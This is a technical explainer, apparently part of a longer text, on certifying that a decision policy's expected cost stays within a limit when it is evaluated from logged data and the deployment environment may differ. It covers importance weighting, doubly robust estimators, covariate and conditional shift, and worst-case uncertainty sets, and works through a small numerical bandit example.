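# Certifying a cost limit from logged data when the deployment environment may differ

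## Logged data, cost limits and the ways an environment can change

Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made by one rule to estimate what another rule would cost. A decision rule, or *policy*, gives the probability of each available action in each situation. The *behaviour policy* produced the records, and the *target policy* is the one whose cost we want to estimate before using it. For each decision, the records, or logs, contain the situation (the *context*), the action and the cost that followed.

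People evaluate a policy from logged data when a trial run would be expensive, risky or unethical. *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022) lists health care, education and robotics among the fields concerned. The difficulty is that a log records only the outcome of the action that was taken. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a website that records whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it showed, but has no such record for the advertisements it didn't show. Similarly, a doctor sees how a patient fared under one treatment but not how the patient would have fared under another. When the target policy would have acted differently, the log therefore doesn't contain the cost of that action.

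Most of this literature describes rewards to maximise, and a cost is a reward with the opposite sign. The question here is whether the target policy's expected cost in deployment stays within a fixed *cost limit* $\ell$, which is narrower than asking how good the policy is. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) formalises this for a learning algorithm, which it calls δ-safe if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the algorithm executes has an expected cost within the limit. Changing $\delta$ changes how often the claim about cost may be wrong, but not how much cost is acceptable.

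### One decision or many

In a *contextual bandit*, the policy sees a context and chooses an action, which has an immediate cost but does not affect the next context. Showing advertisements to a stream of unrelated visitors roughly fits this model. A long course of medical treatment needs a *Markov decision process* instead, because today's drug changes the patient's condition at later visits. In a Markov decision process, each action also moves the system to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and the quantity of interest is the total cost over all steps. Uehara and colleagues treat the bandit as the special case with a single step.

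A small bandit is enough to show most of the difficulties. Suppose each case either ends in an incident, at cost 1, or does not, at cost 0, so that expected cost is simply the incident rate. The operator will accept a rate of at most 10%, so $\ell = 0.10$. In the logged environment 90% of contexts are easy, and under the target policy 3% of those would end in an incident. The other 10% are hard, with a rate of 23%. The overall rate is

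$$0.9 \times 0.03 + 0.1 \times 0.23 = 0.05,$$

which is half the limit. Except where sampling error is the point at issue, take these rates as exact, as if the logs were endless.

### Estimating the cost of a policy that has not run

The rates of 3% and 23% belong to the target policy, and the behaviour policy chose the logged actions, so the operator has to infer them. The oldest method is *importance weighting*. Write $x_i$, $a_i$ and $c_i$ for the context, action and cost in the $i$-th of $n$ records, $\pi$ for the target policy and $\pi_b$ for the behaviour policy. The estimate is

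$$\hat C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_b(a_i \mid x_i)}\, c_i .$$

If the behaviour policy took some action one time in ten and the target policy would take it one time in two, each record of that action gets a weight of five. Let $P_0$ be the logged environment, meaning the distribution of contexts and of costs given context and action. A record $(x,a,c)$ appears in the logs with probability $P_0(x)\,\pi_b(a \mid x)\,P_0(c \mid x,a)$. Multiplying by the weight replaces $\pi_b(a \mid x)$ with the target policy's probability of the action, which gives the probability of the same record had the target policy been running. The estimate is therefore right on average if the behaviour policy is known.

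The estimate is right on average only under *overlap*, which means the behaviour policy must sometimes take every action that the target policy might take. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) gives the bias when overlap fails, which is equivalent to counting the outcome of every unlogged action as zero. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) notes that a lower bound on reward remains valid, since the error can only make the estimate too low. For costs, the same error is dangerous because it makes unlogged actions appear to have no cost. One repair, for costs between 0 and 1, is to weight $1-c$ instead of $c$, bound its expectation from below and subtract the result from 1, so that unlogged actions count as having the maximum cost of 1.

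Large weights are the other problem. Thomas and colleagues drew 100,000 runs of twenty steps each on a simplified version of mountain-car, a standard toy control problem. The true average return had to lie between 0 and 1, and the weighted returns averaged 0.191. But the largest weighted return was about 316, and the largest possible one was about $10^{9.4}$. When such large values are possible but rare, the average can look stable over many runs and then jump when one occurs.

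The alternative, known as the direct method, is to fit an *outcome model* that predicts cost from context and action, then average its predictions over the actions the target policy would take. This estimate usually varies less from one sample to the next, but it carries over any error in the model. Dudík and colleagues note that a model fitted without regard to the target policy may be accurate mainly for contexts and actions that matter little to that policy's cost. The *doubly robust* estimate starts from the outcome model's prediction and adds an importance-weighted average of the model's errors on the logged actions. It converges on the right value if either the outcome model or the model of the behaviour policy is correct.

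The name "doubly robust" has caused some confusion. Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020) point out in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* that doubly robust estimators deal with statistical noise and misspecified models within one unchanging environment. These estimators do not protect against changes in the environment.

### What an upper confidence bound means

An estimate of 5% is not a guarantee, because another set of logs would have given another number. An *upper confidence bound* at level $1-\delta$ is a number $U$, computed from the logs, that falls below the true expected cost in at most a fraction $\delta$ of repeated draws of the logs. If $U \le \ell$, the analyst declares the policy within the limit. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) computes both upper and lower confidence bounds without executing the policy.

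The simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality. If every weighted cost lies between 0 and $b$, then

$$U = \hat C + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For the small bandit, with $\delta = 0.05$, weights no larger than 5, and an estimate that happens to equal the true rate of 5%, $U$ is 11.1% with 10,000 records. The operator therefore cannot certify the policy, even though its true rate is half the limit. With 100,000 records, $U$ is 6.9% and the policy passes.

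Real bounds can be far worse or somewhat better than this. On the mountain-car data, Thomas and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality and got a lower bound of about −5.8 million on a quantity that cannot be negative. Their own inequality, which trims the extreme weights, gave 0.154 from the same runs. They also tried it on an advertising simulator fitted to data from a large company's website. The new policy earned about 0.086 clicks per run, against 0.0765 for the old one, and with two million logged runs their 95% lower bound reached 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. Sampling error is therefore a serious obstacle in its own right, though collecting more data can usually reduce it.

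The 95% in such a statement covers random variation in the logs drawn from $P_0$, but not the chance that the target policy will run in a different environment.

### The assumption that the environment stays put

The deployment environment, $P_1$, is the one in which the target policy will actually run. Importance weighting, outcome models, their doubly robust combination and the confidence bounds built on any of them all assume $P_1 = P_0$. Dudík and colleagues explicitly assume that contexts are drawn independently from one distribution and that the distribution of rewards given context and action does not change over time. This is still the usual starting point, and *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) also assumes a stationary distribution of contexts. Blanchet and colleagues consider the assumption often false, or at best a crude approximation.

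In the importance-weighted estimate the assumption is hard to see, because it sits in the factors that cancelled. If deployment takes place in $P_1$, the correct weight for a record is

$$\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)} \times \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_b(a \mid x)} \times \frac{P_1(c \mid x,a)}{P_0(c \mid x,a)} .$$

The usual estimate keeps the ratio of the two policies and sets the ratio of context probabilities and the ratio of cost probabilities to 1. An operator who wrote both policies knows the policy ratio exactly. The other two ratios depend on the deployment environment, from which there may be no data.

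Collecting more logs does not help with this. Write $C(\pi;P)$ for the expected cost of the target policy in environment $P$. The error of the estimate splits into two parts:

$$\hat C - C(\pi;P_1) = \big[\hat C - C(\pi;P_0)\big] + \big[C(\pi;P_0) - C(\pi;P_1)\big].$$

The bracket containing $\hat C$ shrinks as $n$ grows, but the other bracket does not depend on $n$. Suppose hard contexts make up 40% of deployment instead of 10%. The incident rate is then $0.6 \times 0.03 + 0.4 \times 0.23 = 0.11$, which breaks the limit. The loose bound of 11.1% from 10,000 records would have happened to cover this rate and kept the policy out of use. The tighter bound of 6.9% from 100,000 records would have let the policy through, because the extra records only reduced uncertainty about the environment where the data was logged.

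Survey statisticians call this effect the Big Data Paradox. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues examined estimates of first-dose COVID-19 vaccination among American adults in early 2021. One of the surveys, run through Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. By the end of May it put uptake at 70%, compared with 53% in the official figures, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox Harvard researchers say* (2021). The mistake has the same form, a very precise estimate for the wrong population, although no policy was being evaluated.

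Some evidence comes from off-policy evaluation itself. Natsubori and colleagues used data from a video app to build ten artificial domains with different mixes of users, then estimated the reward a new policy would get in one of them, the target domain. Estimators that pooled the logs of all ten domains had high bias throughout. In a further experiment on learning policies, pooling helped when the target domain had one record per action. With thirty records per action, the pooled versions of the standard methods did worse than the versions that used only the target domain's data. Data from other domains can therefore help when the target domain has very little, but it still introduces bias.

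### Covariate, conditional and transition shift

The context ratio and the cost ratio in the full weight correspond to two ways an environment can change. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of contexts changes while the cost given context and action stays the same. The jump from 10% to 40% hard contexts was purely covariate shift. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) describes a real example in tutoring software. The context is an estimate of the student's proficiency, and only students who keep working appear in the later rounds of the logs. These students may be more motivated or more able than those who left, so the mix drifts from round to round. The estimates also spread out as records lengthen, because the statistical model pulls students with short records toward the middle of the scale. This second change may not be pure covariate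 shift, because a proficiency score based on five answers means something different from the same score based on five hundred, so the outcome given the score may change too.

*Conditional shift*, which many authors call concept drift, is a change in the distribution of cost given context and action. Blanchet and colleagues imagine a firm that takits recommendation policy from the United States to an emerging market. Young, educated Americans tend to store their data in the cloud, but people of the same age and schooling in the new market, under different privacy rules, may prefer to buy flash drives. The response therefore differs even though the recorded context is the same. If both incident rates in the small bandit double, to 6% and 46%, while the mix stays at 90 and 10, the overall rate is exactly 10% and the policy has no margin left.

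An operator can often detect covariate shift before deploying the policy by sampling contexts from the new market. Conditional shift does not show up in the contexts. Costs from the new environment would reveal it, but the operator does not have them before deployment. This is the main reason for considering the worst case over a set of possible environments, called an *uncertainty set*.

*Transition shift* is a change in the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. It needs more than one step, so the small bandit cannot illustrate it. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step by a fixed rule. The obstacles' positions change, but there is no transition shift because the rule stays the same. If the obstacles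 begin to move at random, or two cells at a time, the transition probabilities have changed. The total cost can then rise even if the cost of each state stays the same, because the system can spend more of its time in high-cost states.

Wibowo and colleagues also distinguish these changes in the environment from a failure of overlap, which often goes by the same name. A new policy may reach states that the behaviour policy rarely visited, so the data it meets will look unlike the logs even if the environment has not changed. The logs contain little data from those states, and further logging under a more exploratory behaviour policy can fix that.

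## Carrying a cost estimate over to a population whose covariates are known

Covariate shift is the easiest kind of change to handle, because an operator can often observe the new contexts before running the policy. A hospital considering a treatment rule tested elsewhere has no record of what the rule would cost for its own patients, but it can look up their ages and diagnoses. Statisticians call such recorded features *covariates*. If the cost given context and action is the same in both places, the logs and the new covariates together determine the cost in deployment.

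### Two ratios on each logged cost

In the deployment environment $P_1$, the target policy's expected cost is an average over contexts, then over the actions the policy would take:

$$C(\pi;P_1) = \sum_x P_1(x) \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, E_1[c \mid x,a].$$

The logs contain no costs from $P_1$. If the mean cost given context and action does not change, though, $E_0[c \mid x,a]$ from the logged environment can take the place of $E_1[c \mid x,a]$. This substitution turns the expression into what researchers on causal inference call a *transport formula*: the costs come from one population and the mix of contexts from another. Multiplying and dividing by the probabilities with which contexts and actions entered the logs then gives

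$$C(\pi;P_1) = E_0\!\left[\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)} \cdot \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_b(a \mid x)}\; c\right].$$

This is the earlier full weight with the ratio of cost probabilities set to 1. It requires overlap in contexts as well as in actions. The ratio of context probabilities, $w(x) = P_1(x)/P_0(x)$, is called the *covariate density ratio*.

Suppose 30% of deployment contexts in the small bandit are hard, compared with 10% in the logs. Each hard record then gets a covariate weight of 3 and each easy one a weight of about 0.78. The expected cost is $0.7 \times 0.03 + 0.3 \times 0.23 = 0.09$, so the policy passes. If 40% are hard, the cost is 0.11 and it fails. For a hard share $h$ the cost is $0.03 + 0.20h$, which reaches the limit of 0.10 at $h = 0.35$. A sample of 100 deployment contexts, 30 of them hard, is too small to show that $h$ is below 0.35, because the 95% upper confidence limit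 on $h$ is about 0.375. With 300 hard contexts out of 1,000, the upper confidence limit is 0.324, which is low enough.

Unequal weights also make the logs less informative. The usual measure is Kish's *effective sample size*, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision. The covariate weights leave 69% of the sample when the hard share is 30%, and half of it when the share is 40%. In the logged environment, 100,000 records gave an upper bound of 6.9%, 1.9 points above the estimate. If 10,000 of those records are hard and the hard share is now 30%, applying Hoeffding's inequality with each record's own largest possible weight gives a margin of 2.3 points, which is 1.9 divided by $\sqrt{0.69}$. The upper bound is then 11.3%, so the operator cannot certify a policy whose true cost is 9%. Reducing the margin to one point would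 take about 540,000 records, even with the 30% share known exactly.

### Estimating the ratio and the cost

With two kinds of context, the operator can find $w(x)$ by counting. With many covariates, the operator has to estimate it, commonly by pooling the two samples of contexts and training a classifier to predict which sample each context came from. The density ratio is the odds that a context came from deployment, multiplied by the logged sample size over the deployment sample size. For example, if 100,000 logged contexts include 10,000 hard ones and 1,000 deployment contexts include 300, the odds for a hard context are 300/10,000 = 0.03, and multiplying by 100,000/1,000 = 100 gives the weight of 3.

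How precise can any estimate be in this setting? Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, derive an *efficiency bound*, the smallest mean squared error that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples. For $n$ logged records and $m$ deployment contexts it is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n} E_0\!\left[ w(x)^2 \left(\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_b(a \mid x)}\right)^{2} \mathrm{Var}(c \mid x,a) \right] + \frac{1}{m} \mathrm{Var}_1\big[v(x)\big],$$

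where $v(x)$ is the target policy's expected cost in context $x$. The term with $1/n$ comes from noise in the logged costs, which the squared weights magnify. The term with $1/m$ comes from not knowing the deployment mix exactly.

Suppose the two policies always agree, so every policy ratio is 1, and the operator has 100,000 logged records and 1,000 deployment contexts, with a 30% hard share in deployment. The smallest possible standard error is then about 0.32 percentage points. More than four-fifths of the squared error comes from the deployment sample, so the operator would gain far more from another thousand contexts, which don't need recorded costs, than from another hundred thousand logged decisions. The hard records make up a tenth of the log but account for about nine-tenths of the noise from the logged data.

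Kato and colleagues also give a doubly robust estimator that reaches this bound. It has the form

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat w(x_i)\, \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_b(a_i \mid x_i)} \big[c_i - \hat f(x_i,a_i)\big] + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \hat v(z_j),$$

where $\hat f$ is an outcome model fitted to the logs, $z_j$ is a deployment context, and $\hat v(z_j)$ averages the model's predictions over the target policy's actions. The sum over deployment contexts is the transport formula with estimated costs. The sum over logged records is the usual doubly robust correction, with the covariate ratio added to the weights.

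If the outcome model is right, its errors average to zero whatever the weights, and only the transport formula remains. If the weights are right instead, the weighted predictions in the correction cancel the predictions averaged over deployment, leaving the properly weighted costs. The weights here are the product of both ratios. In an ordinary randomised experiment the analyst knows the behaviour policy, so double robustness guarantees convergence. Kato and colleagues point out that this guarantee is lost under covariate shift, because the analyst still has to estimate $w(x)$.

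The procedure uses *cross-fitting* to keep overfitting in flexible models from biasing the estimate. The analyst splits both samples into folds, fits the ratios and the outcome model on all folds but one, evaluates the formula on the fold left out, repeats this for every fold, and averages the results. The usual normal confidence interval is then valid if both fitted parts converge and the product of their errors shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, as it does when each error is of slightly smaller order than $n^{-1/4}$. This requirement is stronger than the one for the estimate to converge, which needs only one of the two parts to be correct. An analyst with one good model and one bad one may therefore have an estimate that converges but no valid upper confidence bound.

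The researchers turned standard classification datasets into bandit problems. They took 800 cases from each and assigned about 70% to the logs and the rest to the deployment sample, with probabilities that depended on the covariates. On the Vehicle dataset, the doubly robust estimator had a mean squared error between 0.019 and 0.037, depending on the behaviour policy, while the better of two versions of pure weighting had errors between 0.233 and 0.576. But on the SatImage dataset, with actions logged entirely at random, weighting alone did better (0.022 against 0.154). Even with a mean squared error of 0.019, a typical estimate is off by 0.14 on a quantity between 0 and 1, so with a few hundred records none of these estimators would have been much use for certifying a cost limit of 10%.

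### Carrying over the results of a trial

Medical and social researchers call this the problem of *external validity*, because the people in a randomised trial differ from those who will later get the treatment. Pearl and Bareinboim used causal diagrams that mark where the two populations may differ. These diagrams help determine whether the trial and data from the new population are enough to identify the treatment's effect in that population. Kato and colleagues observe that Pearl and Bareinboim's transport formula leads essentially to the direct method, which averages predicted outcomes over the new contexts, and that Pearl and Bareinboim do not address efficient estimation from a finite sample.

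Dahabreh and co-authors study how to extend a trial's result to everyone eligible for it. Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2021), in *Is it who you are or where you are?*, cite them for a condition that much of this literature uses: the average treatment effect at each covariate value found in the new population is the same in that population as in the trial. Without this condition, the transported number is the effect the trial site would have shown if its participants had had the new population's covariates. It does not establish whether the new population responds in the same way.

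A cost certificate needs a stronger assumption than this: the mean cost itself, given context, must be unchanged for each action the target policy may take. A treatment effect is a difference between two arms, so anything that raises the cost equally in both arms cancels out. If everyone in a new region has a five-point higher risk under either treatment, the trial's effect still carries over, but a policy's cost will rise from 9% to 14%.

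### How much of the difference between places do covariates explain?

With trials run at many sites, an analyst can check the assumption of stable outcomes directly by reweighting every site to the same covariate mix and seeing whether the differences between sites disappear. Lu and colleagues did this with three American experiments on welfare-to-work programmes between 1988 and 1994, which covered 59 sites and 69,399 people. Access to a job training programme was randomised within each site, and the outcome was employment two years later. The data included 23 covariates, including earlier earnings, number of children and schooling.

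The researchers chose weights that made each site's average covariates close to those of the whole pool and kept the treated and control groups comparable, with a penalty on very unequal weights. They did this instead of estimating density ratios and dividing. A method like this can work from the target population's averages alone, without individual records. The weights removed 80% of the covariate imbalance, but they also cut the average effective sample size by about 70%, and the median per site fell from 729 to 181.

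Reweighting barely reduced the differences between sites. The standard deviation of the true effects across sites fell from 6.0 to 5.7 percentage points, so the measured covariates explained less than 10% of the variance. The rest must come from features of the sites, such as how they ran the programme, or from unrecorded features of the participants. But this estimate is uncertain, as the 95% interval for the reweighted standard deviation runs from 3.6 to 8.3 points. If the original 6.0 is treated as fixed, the low end would mean that covariates explain almost two-thirds of the variance, and the high end would mean that reweighting increased the differences between sites.

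The result also concerns effects, not costs. Still, it gives little reason to expect that a new site will look like the old one after reweighting. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, likewise found covariate adjustment insufficient across two large replication projects in the social sciences.

When some outcomes from the new environment are available, an analyst can split the change in average cost into a covariate part and a conditional part. The size of each part depends on the mix of contexts used to measure the conditional part. If hard contexts in the small bandit go from 10% to 40% and both incident rates double, to 6% in easy contexts and 46% in hard ones, the average cost rises from 5% to 22%. The conditional part is 11 of those 17 points when measured at the deployment mix, which is the convention in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), and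 5 when measured at the logged mix.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, measure it on a *shared distribution* instead, proportional to

$$\frac{P_0(x)\,P_1(x)}{P_0(x)+P_1(x)},$$

which puts most of its weight on contexts that are common in both environments. In the bandit this gives 6.6 points. The reason for the choice is that nobody can compare the two conditional costs at a context that one environment never produces. What remains of the change is a covariate effect in two pieces, one for moving from the logged mix to the shared one and the other for moving from there to the deployment mix. The shared distribution is a sensible choice but still a choice, so a statement such as "covariates explain a third of the change" needs its reference mix attached.

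Cai and colleagues applied the method to the accuracy of a model that predicts employment from census data. The model, trained on West Virginia data, was right for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland. The conditional part of the drop was 6.3 points, with a standard error of about 1, and the two covariate parts were 0.8 and 1.4 points. Reweighting West Virginia's records to match Maryland's recorded population would have corrected for little of the drop.

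### Covariates that nobody recorded

The researchers built the Maryland example by withholding one covariate, education. People in Maryland tend to have more schooling, and schooling affects employment. Without education in the data, two people with the same recorded covariates have different chances of a job in the two states, so a shift in an unrecorded covariate looks like a conditional shift. After they added education to the training data, a refitted model reached 70% accuracy in Maryland.

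The same omission would make the cost estimate for the small bandit wrong. Suppose the records don't include whether a case was hard, and the covariates they do contain are unrelated to difficulty. The logs then show only an overall incident rate of 5%. A sample of deployment contexts looks just like the logged contexts, so every covariate weight is 1 and the transported cost is 5%. The true cost, with 40% hard cases, is 11%. Collecting more contexts of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

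Recording more covariates makes stable conditional costs easier to believe, but each additional covariate is another way for the two populations to differ. Suppose ten independent yes-or-no features each go from 10% in the logs to 30% in deployment. Weighting for one feature leaves 69% of the effective sample size, but weighting for all ten leaves $0.692^{10}$, about 2.5%, and the largest weight is $3^{10}$, or 59,049. Lu and colleagues likewise note that overlap becomes harder to secure as the number of covariates grows. An operator who adds covariates to make stable conditional costs more plausible may therefore lose overlap, and should favour covariates with a known bearing on cost over those that are merely available.

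### When the logs barely cover the new population

Two further experiments by Cai and colleagues show the difference between having few records from a group and having none. In the first, they trained the employment model on a sample in which people aged 25 or under were over-represented, then applied it to the general population. The sample included some older people, though few, and reweighting it raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. In the second, the sample had nobody over 25. The decomposition attributed 17 points of lost accuracy to people whose covariates were rare or absent in training, and reweighting could not help because it cannot add missing records. Drawing new training data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

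For a cost limit, an operator can treat uncovered contexts like unlogged actions and count each at the maximum cost. The resulting bound needs no assumption about the uncovered contexts, but it can meet the limit only if they are rare. If a share $u$ of deployment contexts has no counterpart in the logs and the rest average 3% of the maximum cost, the expected cost is at most $0.03(1-u) + u$ of the maximum. This stays within a 10% limit only if $u$ is no more than about 7.2%.

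Poor overlap can cause large errors without any such warning. In a simulation modelled on the welfare-to-work data, Lu and colleagues found that outcome models and doubly robust estimators had errors an order of magnitude larger than those of the other methods compared. They traced this to poor overlap between some sites and the target population. Where overlap is poor, the weights become very large and the outcome model extrapolates, so both parts of a doubly robust estimator can fail together.

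Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits*, change the outcome model so that it reverts to a default guess where the logs contain little data. They set up a game between a predictor and an adversary. The predictor is scored on its improvement over a *base predictor* that the analyst fixes beforehand. The adversary picks the distribution of rewards given context and action that gives the predictor its worst score on the deployment data. This distribution must match, within a tolerance, the average squared reward in the logs and the average products of reward with the features of context and action.

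When the base is a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$, the game has an explicit solution. Rearranged, and written for costs, the predicted mean is

$$\hat\mu(x,a) = \frac{k\,W(x,a)\,\hat f(x,a) + \mu_0}{k\,W(x,a) + 1}, \qquad W(x,a) = \frac{P_0(x)\,\pi_b(a \mid x)}{P_1(x)\,\pi(a \mid x)},$$

where $\hat f$ is a linear prediction learned from the logs and the constant $k$ depends on the fit and on the variance of the base. This ratio is the importance weight turned upside down. Where a case is common in deployment and rare in the logs, an importance weight becomes huge, whereas $W$ goes to zero and the prediction slides towards $\mu_0$. Someone concerned with a cost limit could set $\mu_0$ to the maximum cost, so that ignorance pushes the estimate up. The result would be a cautious estimate, but still not an upper confidence bound.

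The guarantee has the same structure, with Guo and colleagues bounding the mean squared prediction error in deployment by a sum of two parts. The part for the share of deployment cases that the logs cover depends on the fit to the logs and on the largest importance weight. The part for the uncovered share is a bound on the error of the base predictor. The error therefore stays finite when overlap fails, but it is small only if the base predictor was good. The method assumes that the true distribution of rewards given context and action is the same in the logs and in deployment, so the adversary in this game does not represent a changed environment.

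The researchers compared methods on nine classification datasets turned into bandit problems, under 1,260 combinations of behaviour policy, target policy and shift in contexts. They ran one set of comparisons with the true density ratio and another with an estimated one. The robust methods were best in 78% of cases with the true ratio and 68% with the estimated one, which the abstract pools into a single figure of 72%. The comparisons also make every method look somewhat better than it would in practice, because each family of three estimators was represented by its most accurate member, which an operator without cost data from deployment could not identify.

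The most important comparison for deployment is between two versions of the robust methods, one that corrects for the shift in both contexts and actions and one that corrects only for the change of policy. With the true ratio, the full correction was best in 607 of the 1,260 conditions and the partial one in 372. With an estimated ratio, which is what an operator would normally have, the full correction was best in 161 and the partial one in 690. Guo and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difficulty of estimating the distribution of contexts. In these experiments, correcting for covariate shift with a poor estimate was often worse than not correcting for it.

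## What a worst-case cost certificate claims

Reweighting needs a sample of deployment contexts, and it needs costs that stay the same within each context. An operator who lacks the sample, or doubts that the costs are stable, can instead ask for the highest expected cost the target policy would have anywhere in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}_\rho$, whose *radius* $\rho$ fixes how far an environment in the set may lie from the logged environment $P_0$. The *worst-case cost* is

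$$\bar C(\rho) = \sup_{P \in \mathcal{U}_\rho} C(\pi;P),$$

and a *robust certificate* is a statement, at confidence $1-\delta$, that $\bar C(\rho) \le \ell$.

In the small bandit, let the set contain every environment whose share of hard contexts is within $\rho$ of the logged 10%, with the incident rates still at 3% and 23%. The worst of these has a hard share of $0.10 + \rho$ and a cost of $0.05 + 0.20\rho$, which is 7% at $\rho = 0.10$. Suppose the logs hold 100,000 records, 10,000 of them hard, and the estimate is exact. Hoeffding's inequality adds 2.0 percentage points, so the upper bound is 9.0%. The operator can certify, with 95% confidence, that the incident rate is at most 10% wherever at most 20% of contexts are hard and the two rates are as logged.

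### From the set to the deployed policy

The certificate is about a whole set of environments, but the policy will run in only one, $P_1$. The argument that connects them is short:

1. The deployment environment $P_1$ lies in $\mathcal{U}_\rho$.
2. The analyst has computed from the logs a number $B$ that is at least $\bar C(\rho)$, with confidence $1-\delta$.
3. $B \le \ell$.
4. Therefore $C(\pi;P_1) \le \bar C(\rho) \le B \le \ell$, and the deployed policy respects the limit.

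Comparing $B$ with $\ell$ is arithmetic. Data from $P_0$ can support the claim that $B$ is valid if there is enough overlap and the statistical method is sound. For example, *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) gives an estimator of worst-case expected loss that is approximately normal in large samples, so an analyst can compute an ordinary confidence interval from it.

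Data from $P_0$ cannot show that $P_1$ lies in the set. Suppose two hospitals adopt the same policy based on the same logs, with a radius of 0.20 and a worst-case cost of 9%. At one hospital 20% of cases are hard, and the incident rate is 7%. At the other 40% are hard, and the rate is 11%. Any rule that computes a radius from the logs alone must give both hospitals the same radius. A radius of 0.30 would cover the second hospital, but it would also rule out the policy at the first, where the incident rate is within the limit. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) cites a more general result: reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible with no information about the shift beyond the training sample. Evidence that $P_1$ lies in the set has to come from another source, such as records of how much other sites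 or earlier years differed.

The 95% therefore applies to $B$, not to the conclusion that the policy will meet the limit. If the operator thinks there is an 80% chance that $P_1$ lies in the set, the chance of certifying a policy that then exceeds the limit could be as high as 25%, with 5% from sampling error and 20% from the chance that $P_1$ lies outside the set.

The argument also gives only sufficient conditions for meeting the limit, not necessary ones. An environment with no hard cases lies outside a set of radius 0.05, yet its incident rate is only 3%. And if $B$ exceeds the limit, the policy may still meet the limit in deployment. There may have been too few logs, or the deployment environment may not be the worst one in the set.

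### A radius for sampling error and a radius for change

Much of the mathematics of worst-case sets was developed to allow for sampling error, the difference between a finite sample and the environment that produced it. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2020) uses one construction both for sampling error and for a change of environment at deployment. It studies Markov decision processes with a discounted total reward. For each state, it surrounds the logged distribution of actions and next states with a ball of distributions that are close in *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Minimising and maximising the policy's value over all these balls gives a lower and an upper number. With costs in place of rewards, the upper number is the policy's worst-case cost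 over the balls.

In their first application, the policy will run in the environment that made the logs, and the only trouble is that the logs are finite. The radius for state $s$ is

$$\rho_s = D\sqrt{\frac{2\tau_s}{n_s}},$$

where $n_s$ counts the records that start in $s$, $D$ is the largest distance between any two action–state pairs, and $\tau_s$ grows with the confidence required and, slowly, with $n_s$. Apart from a correction of order $1/n_s$, the lower and upper numbers then form a confidence interval for the policy's value. For ten states, values up to 400 and 95% confidence, the formula gives a radius of about 20% of $D$ with 1,000 records per state and 2.2% with 100,000. In simulations with 200 trials per setting, the intervals missed the true value too often when there were only about 200 logged trajectories or fewer. With more data the error rate came down to roughly the intended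 5%.

In the other application, the environment changes, and the radius stays fixed because more logs do not narrow the gap between past and future. Wang and colleagues again give a confidence interval that narrows as the logs grow, but the interval is for the worst-case value over the set. With unlimited logs, it converges to that worst-case value. The policy's actual value in deployment may be better than that by any amount, or worse if the set was too small.

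Their experiment on changed environments shows how much depends on the radius. In one of the two test problems, a machine left alone deteriorated by one step with probability 0.7 in the logs and 0.8 in the future environment, so evaluation from the logs was too favourable. The researchers tuned the radius until the worst-case value fell below the policy's true future value, which they could do because they had written the simulator. The experiment is good evidence that the estimate converges on the worst case as data accumulate, but it assumes that the set is large enough. The researchers also kept the changes small, because a large one would have made the interval too conservative to be useful.

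A radius chosen for sampling error can't replace one chosen for a changed environment, or vice versa. With 100,000 records from the small bandit, the logged share of hard contexts is known to within about 0.2 percentage points, so a radius of 0.002 is enough for sampling error. That radius doesn't cover a deployment share of 40%, which is 30 points away. The opposite mistake is to use a radius chosen for a changed environment but center the set on a small sample as if the sample were $P_0$. If only 4 of 100 logged contexts happened to be hard, a set of radius 0.25 around that sample would include hard shares only up to 29%, with a cost of 8.8%. Around the true share of 10%, the same radius would reach 35% and a cost of 10%.

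According to Li and colleagues, most existing guarantees for this family of methods require the radius to vanish as the sample grows, so they protect against overfitting but not against sizeable shifts. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) makes the same distinction and calls the choice of a set for an unknown shift "not purely a statistical problem". A constant radius doesn't prove protection against shift either. *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information* (2021) applies a worst-case method with a constant radius $r$ to off-policy evaluation, where the radius controls sampling risk. With $N$ records, the chance of an over-optimistic estimate falls roughly like $e^{-rN}$, and the decision maker sets $r$ by how much of that risk is tolerable. Readers therefore need to know which theorem a certificate's radius comes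 from to tell which risk it covers.

### Putting both into one bound

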